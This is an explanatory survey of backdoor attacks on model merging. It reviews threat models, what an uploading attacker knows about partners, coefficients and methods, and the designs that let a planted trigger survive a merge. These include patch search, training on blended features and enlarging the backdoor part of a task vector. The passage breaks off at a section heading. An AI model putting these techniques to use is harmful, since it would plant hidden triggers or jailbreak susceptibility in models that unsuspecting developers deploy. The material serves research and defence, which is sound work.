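# What an attacker does not know about a model merge: partners, coefficients and methods in backdoor threat models

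## How models are merged and what a backdoor is

Model merging builds a neural network out of existing ones by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. For example, a developer can merge a public model that writes good code with another that is good at mathematics. The result is the same size as each original and will often do both jobs, though sometimes worse than the originals. Much of the appeal is that most methods need neither further training nor the data used to train the original models. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) starts from the usual situation, in which several parties release weights but keep their training data private, and a developer wants to combine their models into one.

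A model can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. A merged model may inherit a backdoor from any one of the models combined to make it. Whether it does depends partly on choices about the merge that the attacker never sees.

### Base models and task vectors

Merging normally starts with models that share a common ancestor, called the base model, which is a large general-purpose model that a developer has trained and released. Other people then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Fine-tuning changes the weights very little. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the changes usually stayed within 0.002 in the language models it examined.

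A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, so it records how much fine-tuning changed each weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and showed that adding task vectors together works well. Adding one whole task vector to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model. Adding two from different image-classification tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models, and the best model built from eight tasks kept 91.2%. Task vectors from different tasks were nearly at right angles to one another, and Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this is why they interfere so little with each other. Adding task vectors requires weights that correspond one to one, so the models must share an architecture. In nearly all of this work, they also share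 a base model.

The general formula multiplies each task vector by a number, the merging coefficient, before adding it:

merged weights = base weights + (coefficient 1 × task vector 1) + … + (coefficient N × task vector N)

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states it in this form, with a separate coefficient for each model. Many methods use the same coefficient for every model.

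Suppose a model has only two weights, with base values (1.00, −0.50), and three people fine-tune it, producing the task vectors (0.40, −0.20), (−0.10, 0.60) and (0.20, 0.30). The task vectors add up to (0.50, 0.70). Multiplying this sum by a shared coefficient of 0.3 gives (0.15, 0.21), and adding the result to the base values gives the merged weights (1.15, −0.29). The third model's contribution is 0.3 × (0.20, 0.30), or (0.06, 0.09). A real model has millions or billions of weights, but each is calculated in the same way.

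### The merging methods

The merger is the person or organisation that carries out the merge. The merger chooses the models, the method, the coefficients and any other settings, which together make up the merge recipe. For any one contributor, the other models in the merge are merge partners.

Simple averaging takes the mean of the models' weights, which is the same as giving each of N task vectors the coefficient 1/N. The person merging the models chooses only which ones to include.

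Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues chose that coefficient by trying values from 0 to 1 on held-out data. They found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 came close to the best result in many cases, though the best value varied a good deal from merge to merge. Later work often fixes the coefficient at 0.3, which is a convention and not part of the method. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), which presents the first backdoor attack designed specifically for merging, describes task arithmetic as using 0.3 regardless of the number of models. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this choice, since 0.3 gave the best average accuracy in its experiments on a standard set of eight image tasks.

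TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge) is meant to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes it as first zeroing the small entries of each task vector. At each weight, TIES then adds the remaining entries to find the sign of the total, averages only the entries with that sign, and multiplies the result by a coefficient. In the two-weight example, if the trimming removes nothing, the entries at the first weight are 0.40, −0.10 and 0.20. Their total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.10 and averages the other two to 0.30. If the second model's entry had been −0.70, the total would have been negative and TIES would have discarded the third model's 0.20. The *BadMerging* formula for TIES sums the surviving entries instead of averaging them, so the size of a model's contribution at a coefficient of 0.3 depends on which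 formula is used.

DARE (drop and rescale) prepares task vectors for merging by another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES. It sets a randomly chosen share p of the entries in each task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p at 0.9, it zeroes 90% of the entries and multiplies the others by ten, which keeps the expected value of every entry unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that dropping 90% of the entries in this way had little effect on the performance of fine-tuned language models, and that the largest models could have 99% dropped. *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025), a review of merging methods, describes dropping as resetting the affected weights to their base values.

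Like DARE, DELLA (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024, *DELLA-Merging*) drops entries at random, but it is more likely to drop small ones. The person merging the models sets an average drop rate and a spread around it. An average of 0.7 with a spread of 0.2 gives the largest entry in a row of weights a 60% chance of being dropped and the smallest a chance of just under 80%. DELLA then rescales the remaining entries and elects signs as TIES does. With a spread of zero, it drops entries the same way DARE does.

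*Model Breadcrumbs* (Davari and Belilovsky, 2023) zeroes the very largest and very smallest changes within each layer, then adds up the rest, multiplied by a strength parameter. It treats the largest changes, which TIES would keep, as outliers that can harm the merged model, and the smallest as noise.

The last three methods calculate part of the recipe from data. RegMean, which Jin and colleagues proposed, treats each linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) as a regression problem. It looks for the weights whose outputs come closest, in squared error, to those of each original layer on that model's own data. The problem has an exact solution:

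merged layer = (sum of Gᵢ)⁻¹ × (sum of GᵢWᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is model i's weight matrix for the layer, and Gᵢ is the inner product of the layer's inputs with themselves, which the model's supplier can share without revealing the data. The coefficient is in effect a matrix that differs for every model and layer. If all the Gᵢ are equal, the formula reduces to simple averaging, which RegMean also uses for weights outside the linear layers. Jin and colleagues had to shrink the off-diagonal entries of Gᵢ to keep some merged models from degenerating. *RegMean++* (2025), an extension of the method, explains this step as a penalty that keeps the merged layer close to the originals.

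AdaMerging learns the coefficients, either one per model or one per layer of each model. It adjusts them to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs as confident as possible, because confident predictions tend to be correct. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the eight image tasks, AdaMerging averaged 80.1% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic and 72.9% for TIES.

Activation-informed merging (AIM) can be added to any merging method. In *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models*, Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues (2025) run general text through the base model and record how strongly each input channel of each layer responds. The merge then makes smaller changes to weights on strongly responding channels. A setting called ω controls how much smaller. With ω at 0.4, a weight on the strongest channel in its layer receives 40% of the change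 the underlying method would have made, and a weight on a channel half as strong receives 70%.

| Method | What the merger sets | What the method works out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | nothing beyond the list of models | the coefficient, 1/N |
| Task arithmetic | one coefficient, by convention or by search on held-out data | nothing |
| TIES | share of entries to keep; coefficient | which entries survive, from their sizes and signs |
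| DARE | drop rate; the method that follows and its coefficient | which entries survive, at random |
| DELLA | average drop rate; spread; coefficient | which entries survive, from their sizes, chance and their signs |
| Model Breadcrumbs | two thresholds; strength | which entries survive, from their sizes within each layer |
| RegMean | how far to shrink the off-diagonal entries | a matrix of coefficients per linear layer, from the models' layer inputs |
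| AdaMerging | one coefficient per model or per layer; a set of unlabelled inputs | the coefficients, from the merged model's predictions |
| AIM | the underlying method; ω; the calibration text | how far to shrink each change, from the base model's activations |

People who merge models also combine parts of different methods. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), a model developer describes its own merging tools, which pair DARE's random dropping with plain task arithmetic in one variant and with TIES's sign election in another.

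These choices can determine whether an ability survives a merge, even without an attack. Deep and colleagues merged a model for following instructions with a model for writing code, varying only the dropping step and keeping the sign election the same. The code model alone scored 27.0 on a benchmark of short Python problems. The merged model scored 0 with no dropping, 9.6 with TIES's trimming, 32.8 with DARE's random dropping and 35.2 with DELLA's.

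### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by altering the training process. For image models, the trigger is typically a small patch with a fixed pattern, which replaces the pixels at a chosen position. The attacker wants the model to classify the original picture correctly but put the patched one in a class the attacker has chosen. In one example from *BadMerging*, a merged model classifies a 120 km/h speed-limit sign with the patch on it as a stop sign. For language models, the trigger can be a word in the prompt, such as "Magic" in an example from *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026).

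Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model classifies 450 out of 500 pictures with the patch as stop signs, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. An attacker needs both to be high, because people are unlikely to merge a model that performs badly on its advertised task.

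Even a model with no backdoor has an attack success rate slightly above zero, because it occasionally gives the attacker's answer by mistake. The term also applies to attacks that don't use triggers. *RogueMerge*, for instance, uses it for jailbreaking, where the attack input is a prompt written to get past a model's safety training and the attacker wants to make the merged model easier to jailbreak.

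### Where the uploaded model enters the merge

The attacker in this literature is a supplier. He or she fine-tunes a public base model, plants a backdoor along the way and uploads the result to a platform such as Hugging Face, with good scores on some useful task to attract downloads. A merger who picks it up subtracts the base weights, as with any other model, and gets the attacker's task vector. *RogueMerge* splits the general formula accordingly:

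merged weights = base weights + (attacker's coefficient × attacker's task vector) + (sum of each partner's coefficient × that partner's task vector)

The attacker knows the base weights on the right-hand side but controls only their own task vector. Whoever merges the models sets the coefficient on that vector or picks a method that calculates it. The last term depends on models the attacker may never have heard of, some of which may not exist yet when the attacker uploads theirs. Interference is the change that these partners' task vectors cause in the behaviour the attacker built into the model. The merge method also matters, because TIES, DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs all alter the attacker's task vector before adding it.

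Before uploading, the attacker can easily test the backdoored model on its own, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1 and no partners. The merged model has different weights. If the attacker supplied the third model in the two-weight example, merging shrank its task vector from (0.20, 0.30) to (0.06, 0.09), and the partners added (0.09, 0.12) unrelated to the backdoor. A backdoor that works nearly every time in the uploaded model may therefore do nothing in the merged one, and merging usually does weaken ordinary backdoors.

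An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive merging has to commit to one task vector before anyone has chosen the other models, the coefficients or the merging method. How well the backdoor survives depends on which of these the attacker can guess and how much a wrong guess weakens it.

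## What someone who uploads a model can and cannot know

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most threat models for attacks on merging allow the attacker one upload and no say in the merge. The attacker can still learn a good deal about the merge from public sources, and several papers give the attacker knowledge that a short summary would leave out.

### What the attacker usually knows

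The attacker can be surest about the base model. Developers of open models publish the architecture and weights, and *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a backdoor attack on language models, assumes that the attacker knows both in full. The attacker also chooses the base, and people who merge the uploaded model will nearly always use others built on the same one. The attacker therefore has to guess which base models are popular, but not which one a particular person will use.

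Attackers also know their own task and have data for it, and they can pick a task that people who merge models want. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Japanese mathematics model made by merging community models from Hugging Face, which were chosen for their Japanese and mathematical reasoning.

Attackers can also collect data beyond their own task. Yuan and colleagues give their attacker a "shadow" dataset, built from several public datasets, to stand in for the tasks that other contributors might bring. In their experiments, it contained no data from the clean partners' tasks, although one of those tasks came from the same benchmark collection as three of the four shadow datasets. The attacker in *RogueMerge* has a small set of examples of the attack itself, such as public jailbreaking prompts.

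The merging methods and their recommended settings are public, so the attacker can read the same papers and run the same code as the person merging the models. *BadMerging* assumes that every merging coefficient lies between 0 and 1. In *RogueMerge*, the attacker prepares for coefficients drawn from a "common range", which the paper calls a heuristic and not a requirement. The attacker therefore knows the coefficient only to within a fairly narrow band. How much further public merge recipes would narrow that band depends on how people merge in practice.

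### What the merger decides later

The attacker knows least about the partners, including how many there are, who made them and which tasks they cover. The attacker does not know the method or the coefficients either, and these unknowns depend on one another. Under simple averaging, the number of partners fixes the attacker's coefficient, which is 1/3 with two partners and 1/10 with nine. An attacker who found out that the merger would average six models would therefore know the coefficient exactly. Finding out that the merger would use AdaMerging would help much less, because its learned coefficients depend on all the partners.

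*RogueMerge* points out that an attacker also cannot verify which checkpoint, or saved version of a model's weights, the merger uses. Other developers have trained popular base models further on general text, and a partner may come from one of these later versions. Its task vector then includes the extra training too. *RogueMerge* tests this by preparing the attack on the original LLaMA-3 and using partners from a version with further pre-training. Under task arithmetic, the backdoor's success rate was 84.3%, compared with 99.3% when the checkpoints matched. The jailbreaking rate was 71.5%, compared with 69.8%. The attack can therefore survive a mismatch, but this test covers only one alternative checkpoint, so the effect of a larger mismatch remains unknown.

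The attacker also does not know what happens after the merge. Whoever merges the models might fine-tune the result, merge it again with others or put a filter in front of it. Threat models cover this stage only briefly. *RogueMerge* covers it most fully, allowing for a defender who can examine every contributed task vector and the merged model, repair what looks wrong before release, and add guardrails afterwards.

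### No feedback before the merge

Before uploading a backdoored model, the attacker can test it by merging it with public models, but these tests only cover the partners, coefficients and methods that the attacker thought to try. If someone else later merges the uploaded model and keeps the result private, the attacker may never learn that the merge took place. If that person publishes the merged model, the attacker can download it and test the trigger, but can only use the findings to improve the next upload.

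Not knowing the details of the merge matters because most attacks have settings that an attacker would like to tune against the real target. *RogueMerge* has a setting that controls how much interference the attack is designed to withstand. The attack's success levels off as this setting rises, so the attacker can choose a high value without any information from the person doing the merge. An attack that worked best only within a narrow range of settings would be much harder to tune without that information.

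The threat models also assume that the merger picks the attacker's model. In the open-platform scenario in *BadMerging*, the attacker publishes a model that performs best on its task, and the merger downloads it. The attack success rates in this literature therefore apply only when the model is selected. They don't account for the chance that nobody merges it, which may be the most likely outcome for an ordinary upload.

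### Assumptions that are easy to miss

*BadMerging* states that its attacker does not know the other tasks, the merging algorithm or the coefficients. However, its experiments use CLIP-type models, which have two parts. A visual encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for the name of each class, such as "stop sign". The model picks the class whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. People who fine-tune and merge these models usually freeze the text encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, because training it takes more computation and brings no benefit.

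The attacker can therefore work out in advance exactly where "stop sign" will lie in the merged model, whatever the partners are. Only the visual half remains uncertain. The assumption is realistic for CLIP-type models because it follows common practice, but it does not hold for language models, where a merge can change the weights that produce the output. Attackers of language models have a different advantage. Yuan and colleagues note that the attacker can set one fixed sequence of words as the target output for every task, without knowing what answers each task allows.

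A frozen text encoder matters most when the attacker wants to corrupt someone else's task. *BadMerging* calls this an off-task attack, while an on-task attack targets the task that the attacker's own model was trained for. The off-task attacker must name the target class and have a few pictures of it. The experiments used five pictures, along with 300 unrelated class names to stand in for the unknown task's other classes. So the attacker has to guess one class in the partner's task but knows nothing about the rest of it. A stop sign is an easy guess, but "Acura RL", a car model that is the paper's default target, is harder.

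Computing power can also be a hidden assumption. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *LoBAM* that *BadMerging* relies on an attacker who can fine-tune every weight in a large model. Their attacker has only enough computing power for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a less demanding form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they restricted the *BadMerging* attack to LoRA, its success rate fell from about 98% to 47–59% for on-task attacks and 30–42% for off-task ones. They list the other contributors' data, their models and the merging algorithm as unknown to the attacker, but do not mention the coefficients separately.

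MergeBackdoor, presented in *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is one of two attacks that relax the assumption that the attacker supplies only one model. The attacker trains several models together against a simulated merge, so that each is harmless alone and the backdoor appears when someone combines them. Wang and colleagues trained the models in pairs, and added clean models from elsewhere only in a separate set of tests.

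*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrojanMerge, an attack in which the attacker alters both models in a two-model merge so that the merged model complies with harmful requests without needing a trigger. In designing the attack, Li and colleagues assumed that the two models get roughly equal weight. Where the experiments did not specify the merge settings, they searched for the most harmful ones.

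In both cases the attacker knows the crucial partner model because they made it. But the attack only works if one person chooses both of the attacker's models for a merge.

| Attack | What the attacker knows or has | What the attacker does not know | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *BadMerging* | base model; the frozen text encoder; data for one task; for off-task attacks, a class name and a few pictures | other tasks; method; coefficients | one model, with full fine-tuning |
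| Yin and colleagues, *LoBAM* | base model; data for one task; for off-task attacks, a few pictures of the target class | other contributors' data and models; method | one model, with LoRA only |
| Yuan and colleagues, *Merge Hijacking* | base model's architecture and weights; data for one task; a shadow dataset from public sources | number and tasks of partners; method and its settings | one model |
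| Wang and colleagues, MergeBackdoor | the other models in the attacker's own set | method and settings, which the tests vary; any clean models the merger adds | several models, trained together (pairs in the tests) |
| Li and colleagues, TrojanMerge | both models in the merge | no stated list; the tests vary method and settings | both models in the merge |
| Zhang and colleagues, *RogueMerge* | base model; data for one task; a small set of attack examples; a common range for the coefficient | method and its settings; number and identity of partners; their data and task vectors | one model |

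Researchers who design defences mostly assume that the attacker knows little about the rest of the merge. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), the attacker knows neither the other models nor the merging algorithm. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), the attacker controls a single task and has no direct access to the other tasks or the merging process. These are stated assumptions, which the experiments may or may not have enforced.

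### Open platforms and consortia

*BadMerging* describes two settings for its attack. On an open platform, a stranger downloads the attacker's model along with others. In a consortium, several parties, such as companies, agree to merge models that each has trained on its own private data, and one of them secretly plants a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker the same knowledge in both settings, which seems too little for a member of a consortium.

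A consortium member would normally know who the other members are and how many models will go into the merge. If the members include a hospital group and an insurer, their businesses suggest their tasks. The members also have to agree on a base model, which removes most of the doubt about the checkpoint. Some methods can be identified by what contributors must supply. RegMean, for example, needs a matrix calculated from each contributor's data, so an attacker who is asked for that matrix can tell which method will be used. If the consortium uses simple averaging, the attacker can work out the coefficient from the number of members. The partners' weights may well stay hidden until the merge, but a member can expect to receive the merged model and test whether the backdoor still works. If the consortium repeats the merge each year with updated models, the attacker gets another attempt with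 better information.

*BadMerging* gives an idea of how much the extra knowledge helps. In one experiment, the attacker had access to the partners' task vectors, which is more than most consortium members would have before a merge. The on-task success rate rose from 98.14% to 100%, and the off-task rate from 96.28% to 97.93%. These gains are small partly because there was little room for improvement. The attack had been built to work without the information, and an ordinary backdoor, which usually fails after merging, might gain far more. The consortium is therefore probably the more dangerous setting if the attacker is unsophisticated, but it may make little difference to a sophisticated one. A known member is also easier to trace afterwards than an anonymous account.

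### Federated learning as a comparison

Researchers studied a similar problem earlier in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. The classic account is by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. In each round, a central server sends the current joint model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it on private data and returns the change in the weights, and the server combines the changes:

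new joint model = old joint model + (η / n) × (sum of the selected participants' changes)

Here n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate that sets how far the joint model moves in each round. The formula closely resembles task arithmetic, with the old joint model as the base and each participant's change as a task vector. The attacker's position looks similar too, with control over the data, training and final weights of one or a few participants, but not over how the server combines the changes or how the honest participants train. *FAROS* (2026), a defence paper, sets much the same limits. *FedGraph* (2026) adds that a malicious participant can choose which updates to upload.

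The difference is that a federated attacker receives the current joint model each time the server selects the participant it controls, and can change tactics from round to round. Two joint models from different rounds differ by the combined changes of everyone in between, so the attacker can measure the interference that a merging attacker has to guess. *BadMerging* describes federated attackers as also having access to honest participants' gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. That overstates the contrast, at least for the 2018 attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe systems in which even the server cannot inspect an individual participant's changes, and their attack works without seeing them.

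Repeated rounds also help an attacker estimate the coefficient. In model replacement, the attacker enlarges its change to cancel out the averaging. If the change will count for a tenth of the total, the attacker sends it ten times as large. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that an attacker who does not know this factor beforehand can estimate it during training. Someone who uploads a model for a one-off merge has no rounds from which to estimate it, and enlarging the task vector by the wrong amount could ruin the model's performance on its advertised task.

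Failure also matters less to the federated attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful even if it sometimes fails, as long as the joint model has a strong backdoor for at least one round. Training continues even after the joint model has converged, so a malicious participant always has another chance to be selected. In their experiments, a single participant in a single round was enough to give the joint model 100% accuracy on the attacker's task.

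Merging also helps the attacker in other ways. A federated attacker may be one of hundreds or thousands of participants, whereas *RogueMerge* treats merging three to five tasks as common practice, which gives each contributor a much larger share. Later rounds of federated training can also erase a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) warns that the backdoor's effect may gradually vanish when only one participant attacks, and considers model replacement less realistic in practical systems. A one-off merge has no later rounds, so a backdoor that survives it stays in the model unless whoever merged the model trains it further or finds and removes the backdoor.

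## When the merging coefficients are unknown

Zhang and colleagues argue in *BadMerging* that ordinary backdoors fail in merged models because attackers build them at a merging coefficient of 1, while the people merging the models then use a coefficient of around 0.3.

### Why a small coefficient erases an ordinary backdoor

Zhang and colleagues first tested BadNets, an early attack that trains a model to associate a fixed patch with one class. They planted it in a model fine-tuned on CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and merged that model with five clean ones using task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3. The attack success rate fell from 100% in the uploaded model to 4.99% in the merged one. Success rates for three other attacks designed for single models fell from at least 89% to between 0.7% and 21%.

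At a coefficient of 0, the merged model contains only the base model and the clean partners, none of which learned anything about the trigger, so it classifies a picture by its ordinary content. At a coefficient of 1, the attacker's whole task vector is present, and the partners barely disturb the backdoor because their training never involved the trigger. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of pictures with the trigger (the numbers that the visual encoder produces for each one) as the coefficient varies between these values. At 1, the features form a tight cluster that the model assigns to the target class. As the coefficient falls, each picture's features move out of the cluster, and near 0 they are scattered according to what the pictures show.

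The attacker's advertised skill survives the same shrinking much better than the backdoor does, probably because the base model already has part of that skill. In these experiments, the base model averaged 59% accuracy on the six tasks, and merging raised that to about 76%. A scaled-down task vector can add to this existing ability, but it may be too weak to make a backdoor override the correct answer.

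Merging removes ordinary backdoors from language models even more completely. In *RogueMerge*, a backdoor planted by standard fine-tuning worked every time before merging and never afterwards, under all four methods in the main comparison. The attacker wants an exact sequence of words, which the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so small errors compound. If merging cut the chance of each correct token to 90%, the model would produce a ten-token target in full only about 35% of the time. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers, uses this dilution as a defence. It merges two models with coefficients of 0.5 each, on the basis that this is small enough to weaken a backdoor.

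### A worked example

Take one picture with the trigger, and let its margin be the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The model gives the attacker's answer when the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is −2 at a coefficient of 0 and 3 at a coefficient of 1, and changes linearly in between:

margin = −2 + 5 × coefficient

The margin reaches zero at a coefficient of 0.4, so the backdoor works only above that value. If the merger averages the attacker's model with one other, the coefficient is 0.5, the margin is 0.5 and the backdoor works. With three models, the coefficient is 1/3, the margin is about −0.33 and the backdoor fails. It also fails under task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, where the margin is −0.5. An attacker who tests only the uploaded model measures a margin of 3, which doesn't reveal that the backdoor can fail after merging.

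A picture with a margin of −a at coefficient 0 and b at coefficient 1 has a threshold of a / (a + b). The attack success rate at a given coefficient is the share of pictures whose threshold lies below it, so the BadNets result means that about one picture in twenty had a threshold below 0.3. Simply training the backdoor harder is a poor remedy, because the margin it needs in the uploaded model rises steeply as the coefficient falls. With a at 2, the backdoor needs a margin above 4.7 to survive at 0.3 and above 18 to survive at 0.1.

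The straight line is a simplification. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), which treats a backdoor as a task vector, notes that research on merging commonly assumes that the effects of task vectors add up. It says that whether they do depends on the size of the model and the amount of pre-training. Even when the effects add up, a margin may not change at a constant rate.

Published attacks get a backdoor past its threshold mainly by raising the margin at a coefficient of 0 or by enlarging the malicious part of the task vector.

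### Making the trigger work at both ends

In the *BadMerging* attack, the attacker first looks for a patch that already pushes a clean model towards the target class, before any backdoor training. The attacker searches on the base model because the ideal model for the search, the merge of the clean partners, does not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues justify this substitution by noting that task vectors from different tasks are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042 (0 would be an exact right angle). Even without the attacker's model in the merge, a patch found on the base model fooled the merge of the five clean partners on 96.44% of pictures from the attacker's own task. For an off-task attack, the figure was 61.08%.

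The attacker then trains a backdoor that responds to the same patch, so the trigger also works at a coefficient of 1. As the coefficient changes, the features move from one position to the other. If both positions lie inside the target class, the positions between them should too. In the worked example, the margin would be perhaps 1 at one end and 3 at the other, and the attacker would not have to guess a threshold.

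Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack that succeeds at both ends of the coefficient range can still fail in between. If the margin followed the curve 1 − 6c + 8c², where c is the coefficient, it would be 1 at c = 0 and 3 at c = 1, but negative for every coefficient between 0.25 and 0.5, including the usual 0.3. They attribute the problem to the curved boundary of the target class, since a straight path between two points inside a region can leave it where the boundary bends inwards.

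For CLIP-type models, the path seems more likely to bend than the boundary. These models classify a picture by the inner product of its features with fixed text features, so each class occupies a convex region with flat sides, and a straight path between two points in that region stays inside it. But a network's output is not linear in its weights, so the features at a merging coefficient of 0.3 need not lie on the straight line between the features at 0 and 1.

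The proposed remedy is to train on blended features. The attacker mixes a picture's features from the base model with its features from the backdoored model, in varying proportions, and trains the backdoored model until the blend is also classified as the target class. The blends imitate merges at intermediate coefficients. They probably also widen the margin at a coefficient of 1, because where the patch fails to fool the base model, the blend succeeds only if the backdoored model makes up the shortfall. Blending beat ordinary backdoor training on all the model sizes tested. The gain was larger on the largest model, where ordinary training fell short and blending reached around 90%.

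Zhang and colleagues then tested each half of the design without the other:

| Version of the attack | Uploaded model alone, on-task (%) | After merging at 0.3, on-task (%) | After merging at 0.3, off-task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.41 |
| Patch that fools the base model, no backdoor training | 0.45 | 18.2 | 48.35 |
| Backdoor training on blends, ordinary patch | 100 | 21.76 | 6.58 |
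| Both | 100 | 98.14 | 96.28 |

On-task success for this kind of patch fell from 96.44% at a coefficient of 0 to 18.2% at 0.3, and was 0.45% in the fine-tuned model alone. It fell because the attacker's model, here without a backdoor, has learned to classify CIFAR100 pictures well, and this training works against the patch. Backdoor training by itself shows the opposite pattern, with perfect success at 1 and weak success at 0.3. Together, the two do much better than the sum of their separate results because the patch works best at low coefficients and backdoor training at high ones.

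The results for the patch alone also show that some of this success does not come from the merge. If a patch fools the base model, anyone who merges that base is somewhat exposed to it, whether or not they download the attacker's model. The uploaded model matters most for on-task attacks, where a clean model for the same task would have suppressed the patch.

Evidence for the two-ended design comes from CLIP-type image models. Yuan and colleagues tried *BadMerging* on language models and got a 0% success rate, but they left out the trigger search, which is half the design. Their version also scored 0% before merging, so the backdoor never worked and the test can't show how coefficients affect it.

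### Enlarging the malicious part

The alternative keeps an ordinary trigger and changes the size of the backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* writes the attacker's task vector as a sum:

attacker's task vector = clean part + backdoor part

The clean part carries the advertised skill. A merging coefficient shrinks both parts equally, so the attacker can enlarge the backdoor part in advance to compensate. In *LoBAM*, Yin and colleagues fine-tune one model on poisoned data and another on clean data for the same task, and use the difference between them as the backdoor part:

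uploaded weights = benign weights + λ × (malicious weights − benign weights)

When λ is 1, the formula returns the malicious model. Larger values amplify its differences from the benign model. Yuan and colleagues apply the same idea in *Merge Hijacking*. They take the difference between a poisoned and a clean model trained on the shadow dataset, sparsify it, scale it up and add it to the base model, then fine-tune the result on the advertised task.

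If the backdoor part accounts for the whole change in margin in the worked example, enlarging it has the same effect on the margin as raising the coefficient by the same factor. The margin becomes −2 + 5 × enlargement factor × coefficient.

| Enlargement | Margin at 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | at 0.5 | at 1 (unmerged upload) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Twofold | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
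| Fourfold | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

An attacker who knew that the coefficient would be 0.5 would not need to enlarge the backdoor part. For the backdoor to work at 0.1 as well, the attacker would have to enlarge that part at least fourfold. If whoever merges the model then uses 0.5, the backdoor part enters the merge at twice the strength it had in training. The same weights also process ordinary inputs, so a change that was harmless at its original size can spoil ordinary answers when it is several times larger. The excess is greatest in the unmerged upload, where the backdoor part has four times its original strength, and that model has to perform well enough to attract downloads.

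Yuan and colleagues measured this trade-off in a merge of three language models. With no enlargement, the backdoor worked on every triggered input from the two partners' tasks but on none from the attacker's own task, which was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They do not explain this difference. Success on the attacker's task was 55.6% at 1.5 times the original size and 100% at twice the size, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. At three times the size, accuracy on the partners' tasks fell from about 85% to 69.8% and 75.0%. An enlargement that was too small and one that was too large thus differed by only a factor of two. Both effects depend on the enlargement multiplied by the coefficient, so once the attacker has fixed the enlargement, the coefficient can vary by only a similar factor of two, while the range from 0.1 to 0.5 spans a factor of five.

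The right enlargement also depends on the base model. Yuan and colleagues ran LoBAM on the same merge with λ at 2, and its success rate on the attacker's task was 0.4% with Llama-3-8B, 75.6% with Qwen-7B and 87.6% with Mistral-7B. Raising λ to 3.5 brought all three to 100% but ruined the uploads. Before merging, the Llama upload scored 6% on its advertised task with λ at 2 and 0% with λ at 3.5, so anyone who tried it would have rejected it. LoBAM was designed for image models, and a more carefully adapted version might do better. The *Merge Hijacking* upload scored 80.8% on its advertised task, the same as a clean upload, because the final round of fine-tuning repairs the damage. That repair covers the task the attacker trains on, which someone merging models is also most likely to check.

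On image models, LoBAM had more room to increase λ. Yin and colleagues varied it from 1 to 10 under task arithmetic. The success rate of on-task attacks rose from 57% and leveled off at a λ of about 3.5, while that of off-task attacks rose from 35% and leveled off at about 4.5. They judged side effects by the upload's distance from the base model. At λ = 6 the distance was 57, close to the 62 of the clean models in the merge, and at λ = 15 it was 158. They note that a merger could exclude an upload that far out with a simple distance limit. However, the comparison with clean models favors the attack, because those models had gone through full fine-tuning, which moves weights a long way, while the attacker used LoRA, which moves them very little. Before enlargement, LoRA-trained malicious models were only 4 to 9 from the base, so an upload at 57 ought to stand out in a merge of LoRA models.

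Yin and colleagues also tried multiplying every weight of the malicious model by λ, and the attack's success rate fell below 1% once λ exceeded 2. They conclude that the attacker must single out the backdoor part. But their test also multiplied the base weights, which would wreck a network with or without a backdoor. It therefore doesn't show how well an attacker would do by enlarging the whole task vector and leaving the base weights unchanged, as attackers do in model replacement in federated learning.

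### Which coefficients the experiments cover

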